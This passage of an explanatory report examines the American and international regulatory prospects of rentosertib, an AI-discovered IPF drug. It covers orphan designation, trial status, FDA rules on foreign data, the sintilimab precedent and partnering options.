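The FDA granted rentosertib orphan designation for IPF in February 2023, a status for drugs that treat diseases affecting fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. If the FDA approved rentosertib for IPF, it normally could not approve another company's version of the same drug for that disease for seven years. Different IPF drugs could still compete with it. The designation also waives the application fee of more than $4 million and gives the company a tax credit worth a quarter of its qualifying trial costs. Trials abroad mostly don't qualify, so Insilico will probably get little or no tax credit for the Chinese Phase III trial.

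To get orphan designation, a company needs a plausible scientific case, which can come from animal studies. The FDA granted rentosertib the designation four months before the Chinese Phase IIa trial began, when no IPF patient had taken the drug in a trial. The agency has no separate category for AI drugs and applied its ordinary criteria, though GEN calls this the FDA's first orphan designation for such a drug.

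Orphan status does not shorten the FDA's review. Other FDA programmes can, but Insilico Medicine's interim report lists none for rentosertib. It does list a fast-track designation, granted in July 2026, for the company's experimental mesothelioma drug.

### The American Phase IIa trial

The FDA cleared a Phase IIa trial in June 2023, and the first patient took a dose in February 2024. According to Insilico Medicine's draft prospectus, the trial had the same four-group design and primary endpoint as GENESIS-IPF.

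The age and lung-function limits given earlier for GENESIS-IPF come from this American trial's registry entry, *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis (IPF)*. The same limits probably applied in China, since the trials shared a design. The entry's statement about not sharing patient data and its longer list of outcomes also belong to the American trial, so the shorter list in the Chinese record is not a sign that Insilico dropped any outcomes.

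Recruitment for the American trial was slow. Insilico planned to enrol 60 patients, and in April 2024 four of its eight American centres were open. Shapiro reported in *Clinical studies of oral IPF treatment INS018_055 advancing in US, China* that the American trial was still seeking patients when the Chinese one had enrolled all 71. A later copy of the registry entry gives a target of 40 patients at 12 centres and describes the trial as a "revised" Phase IIa study of safety. It still lists the trial as recruiting, with an estimated completion date of 28 February 2026. Insilico has not announced how many people took part.

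It has not published any results either. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT05975983*, a page that monitors compliance with the American law on reporting trial results, gives 28 February 2027 as the deadline. The deadline may be later, because the law lets a company delay its results if it certifies that it is still seeking a drug's first approval.

Even complete results from 40 patients would provide little evidence about benefit. With ten people in each group and a standard deviation of 165 mL, about what the Chinese trial recorded, the change in FVC on one dose would have to differ from the change on placebo by roughly 145 mL to be statistically significant. The results would be more useful for assessing safety. If 13% of patients stopped treatment because of liver problems, as may have happened in China, the chance of seeing no such case among the 30 people on the drug would be only about 2%.

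The trial was also meant to measure rentosertib and two of its breakdown products in patients' blood. Those measurements could show whether a given dose produces similar drug levels in American and Chinese patients, which the FDA would want to know before relying on a Chinese trial.

### The larger trial that has not started

Insilico has not formally dropped the combined Phase IIb/III trial that it proposed for the United States in 2025, but it has taken no visible step towards starting it.

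The FDA application for oral rentosertib is inactive, which is the clearest sign that the plan has stalled. Insilico says it inactivated the application itself because of "changes in our R&D strategies". This is different from a clinical hold, which the FDA imposes when it has concerns about a trial, often over safety. Insilico could reactivate the application by sending the FDA a new protocol and waiting 30 days, unless the agency objected. The FDA may terminate an application that stays inactive for five years.

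When Insilico listed its shares in December 2025, it allocated 21% of the net proceeds, HK$493.6 million (about $63 million), to the American trial and HK$390.2 million (about $50 million) to the Chinese one. By the end of June 2026, it had spent nothing on the American trial. It expects to leave the allocation unchanged, "subject to the review of our R&D plan from time to time".

The company also expects to spend the money within three to four years, so by about mid-2030. To do that, it would have to start the American trial well before the Chinese results arrive around the end of 2029, which is hard to reconcile with an inactive application. The spending table may repeat an old plan, since it also still lists the Chinese study as a Phase IIb/III trial. On the August results call, Insilico Medicine (2026) gave a date for the Chinese results but did not mention an American trial of rentosertib.

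The $63 million allocation would not pay for a very large trial. If the Chinese allocation covers the whole cost of treating 320 patients, each costs about $156,000, and $63 million would pay for about 405 patients at that rate. With two equal groups and a standard deviation of 275 mL, a trial of that size would have 80% power to detect a benefit of about 77 mL, slightly larger than nerandomilast's at one year. American trials usually cost more per patient than Chinese ones, so the allocation would probably pay for fewer patients. Insilico could fund a larger trial by adding some of its other cash or finding a partner.

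### What the FDA requires of foreign data

American regulations allow the FDA to approve a drug on foreign data alone if the data apply to the American population and medical practice, competent investigators ran the trials, and the FDA can confirm that the data are valid, by inspecting the hospitals if necessary. The trial does not need an active American application, but it must follow international standards for ethics and record-keeping.

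GENESIS-IPF-3 should easily meet the condition on investigators, because its leaders are prominent lung specialists who have run IPF trials before. Inspection also looks manageable. The FDA would normally visit a sample of the 47 hospitals and need access to the original patient records there.

It will be harder to show that the results apply to American patients. The American and Chinese populations differ in average body weight, other illnesses and some genes that affect how the body handles drugs. A variant near the gene *MUC5B*, the strongest common genetic risk factor for IPF in people of European ancestry, is rare in Chinese people. Nobody knows whether this variant affects the response to rentosertib.

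IPF may also progress faster in American patients, as it did in the placebo group of nerandomilast's Phase III trial. Rentosertib could then have more progression to prevent and might even work better in the United States, but a trial with only Chinese patients can't show this.

Insilico can compare blood levels between the two populations because its Phase I trials in New Zealand and China both tested single doses of 30, 60 and 120 mg in healthy volunteers. Similar levels would support using the same dose in both populations, though they would not show that the drug slows scarring equally well in both. The FDA would also want evidence that the Phase III tablets deliver the drug as well as the capsules in the American trial, if Insilico relied on data from both trials.

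American medical practice may be the bigger obstacle. By 2030, most Americans in treatment for IPF will probably be taking nintedanib, pirfenidone, nerandomilast or a newer drug. If GENESIS-IPF-3 bars background treatment, its placebo patients will receive less treatment than American patients normally do. If the trial allows it, the FDA will want to know how many patients took each drug and whether rentosertib still helped them. Few may have taken nerandomilast, because China approved it less than a year before the trial began.

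### The sintilimab precedent

The FDA's decision not to approve sintilimab shows that a good trial result in China may not be enough for American approval. Sintilimab is a cancer immunotherapy from the Chinese company Innovent, which worked with Eli Lilly to seek approval for it in lung cancer. Their main trial, ORIENT-11, compared sintilimab plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone in 397 patients, all in China. The median time before patients' cancer grew or they died was 8.9 months with sintilimab and 5.0 months without it.

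In February 2022 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should run further trials relevant to American patients before the agency made a final decision. The FDA refused approval the next month and recommended a trial in several countries that would compare sintilimab with standard treatment and measure survival. The table compares the issues in that case with those for rentosertib.

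| Issue | Sintilimab | Rentosertib in GENESIS-IPF-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 397, all in China | 320 planned, all in China |
| Control group | Chemotherapy without the immunotherapy that many American patients were already receiving | Placebo, with the rule on other antifibrotics not announced |
| Main outcome | Time until the cancer grew or the patient died, when rival drugs had been shown to extend life | Rate of FVC decline, a type of measure the FDA has accepted for earlier IPF drugs |
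| Alternatives in the United States | Several approved drugs that worked in the same way | Three approved antifibrotics, none designed to block TNIK |
| FDA advice on the design | Not sought before the trial | Not announced |

Rentosertib would have a better case on two of these points. Its trial's primary endpoint is much closer to what the FDA has accepted before, and the drug would offer patients a new type of treatment. But the trial has the same weakness in its patient population, and possibly in its control group.

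The FDA has been more flexible when American patients had few options. In October 2023 it approved toripalimab, another Chinese immunotherapy, for cancer of the upper throat behind the nose. The main trial had 289 patients in mainland China, Taiwan and Singapore. Another trial would have been slow because this cancer is rare in the United States, and the need was greater because the FDA had not approved any drug specifically for it.

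IPF is legally a rare disease, but enough Americans have it to run trials in the United States. Nerandomilast's Phase III trial enrolled about 200 Americans, and several companies are recruiting IPF patients in the country, so the FDA could reasonably expect Insilico to enroll American patients too. Rentosertib's case is more like sintilimab's than toripalimab's, unless GENESIS-IPF-3 finds a benefit well beyond that of existing drugs.

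### Whether one trial would be enough

For decades the FDA usually expected two convincing trials before it approved a drug. Since 1997, American law has also allowed approval on one adequate and well-controlled trial if "confirmatory evidence" supports it. In February 2026 the agency's leaders wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. Insilico may therefore not need a second Phase III trial just to meet the old two-trial expectation.

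Rentosertib would still need confirmatory evidence. Under the FDA's 2023 draft guidance, this can include data on how a drug works, results in a closely related disease, relevant animal studies, or evidence from other drugs of the same type. Rentosertib reduced scarring in mice and rats, and blood levels of several scarring proteins fell in Phase IIa. But there are no approved TNIK drugs to provide support, and the Phase IIa benefit in FVC was not statistically significant. If the American trial split 40 patients equally between its groups and found the same benefit at 60 mg as the Chinese trial, combining the two would give a difference of about 2.2 standard errors. That would be modest support, and weaker if Insilico had decided to combine them only after seeing the results.

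Relying on one trial also makes its location more important. A company with two Phase III trials can run one in China and the other in the United States and Europe, and similar results would be evidence that the drug helps patients in both places. If GENESIS-IPF-3 is the only Phase III trial, it alone has to show that the drug works and that it would also work in patients unlike the participants.

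The FDA would also have limited safety evidence to review. The American trial will add at most about 30 people to the roughly 312 who will have taken rentosertib elsewhere by the end of Phase III. Because people may take the drug for years and it may harm the liver, the agency could ask for data from more patients before approval, even if it accepted the evidence of benefit.

### Does an AI-designed drug face a different test?

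Although rentosertib was discovered using AI, the FDA would judge it on its safety, effectiveness and manufacturing quality, as it would any other drug. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on using AI to support regulatory decisions explicitly excludes drug discovery. Insilico would not have to justify PandaOmics' selection of TNIK as the drug's target or explain how Chemistry42 generated the molecule. Laboratory tests, animal studies and clinical trials can show what the drug does regardless of how it was discovered.

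The guidance applies when a company uses AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company should define the question the model will help answer and the model's role in answering it. It should then assess how much harm a wrong answer could do, and test the model accordingly. For example, a model would need much stronger evidence if its output alone determined which patients could safely go without monitoring than if doctors checked that output against a laboratory test.

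Some of Insilico's software could fall within these rules if the company used it to produce evidence for its application. An ageing clock that generates ideas for research needs no FDA assessment. If Insilico cited the clock's output as evidence that rentosertib benefits patients, the FDA would want to know how the clock was trained, how accurate it is in people with IPF, and whether a lower score predicts better health. The agency would want similar information about any AI used to estimate missing FVC readings or to predict how patients would have fared on placebo. Insilico has not announced plans to use AI in any of these ways in its application.

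Software that only helps staff write documents is also outside the guidance. Insilico sells a program called DORA that drafts scientific papers, and the company could use similar tools on an FDA application. It would remain responsible for any errors.

Reviewers may question rentosertib more closely because its target, TNIK, is new and they can't draw on years of experience with similar drugs. The same would apply if a chemist had chosen TNIK without a computer.

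### Europe, Japan and the search for a partner

Insilico has not announced any application to European or Japanese regulators for rentosertib. Its interim report lists only two special designations for the drug, orphan status in the United States and breakthrough status in China.

The European Medicines Agency can also accept foreign trials, and it can recommend approval based on one trial if the results are particularly compelling. It too would ask whether Chinese results apply to European patients. European orphan status brings ten years of market exclusivity, but when a satisfactory treatment already exists, the company must show that its drug offers a significant benefit over that treatment. That would be difficult to show with a placebo-controlled trial, unless rentosertib helped patients who were already taking the older drugs.

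Japan has long accepted foreign data with a smaller "bridging" study that tests whether the results carry over to Japanese patients. Chinese data might be easier to bridge to Japan than to the United States, because Chinese and Japanese populations are genetically closer. But Japanese doctors may use different background treatments from those in China, and Japan's regulator would decide how much local evidence it needed.

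A larger company could pay for these trials, but Insilico said in May 2025 that it did not plan to license rentosertib, and in August 2026 it still listed no partner for the drug. Its biggest recent licensing deal, worth up to $2.75 billion with Eli Lilly, covers drugs in preclinical development, so it would not include a drug in Phase III.

Insilico has already divided the rights to other drugs by territory. It licensed an anaemia drug to TaiGen Biotechnology for Greater China and kept the rights elsewhere. It could do the reverse with rentosertib, keeping the rights in China and licensing them elsewhere. It could also share costs, as it does with Hygtia Therapeutics, which owns half the rights to one of Insilico's drugs for brain diseases. On the August call, management said co-development was "not out of the question" for its most promising drugs, though it was not speaking specifically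 about rentosertib.

Waiting for the Phase III result before signing a partner would delay access for patients outside China. Management said on the same call that a licensing deal usually takes six to nine months. If the Chinese results arrive in early 2030, a partner might sign by that autumn and start an international trial in early 2031. A company with many trial centres might recruit patients in about nine months, as Boehringer Ingelheim did for nerandomilast, but slower recruitment might take more than two years. After a year of treatment, several months of analysis and about a year of FDA review, American approval would come between 2034 and 2036.

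OINDPnews reports that in 2023 Insilico planned to ask the FDA for permission to test the inhaled form of rentosertib in people, but the company has announced clearance only in China.
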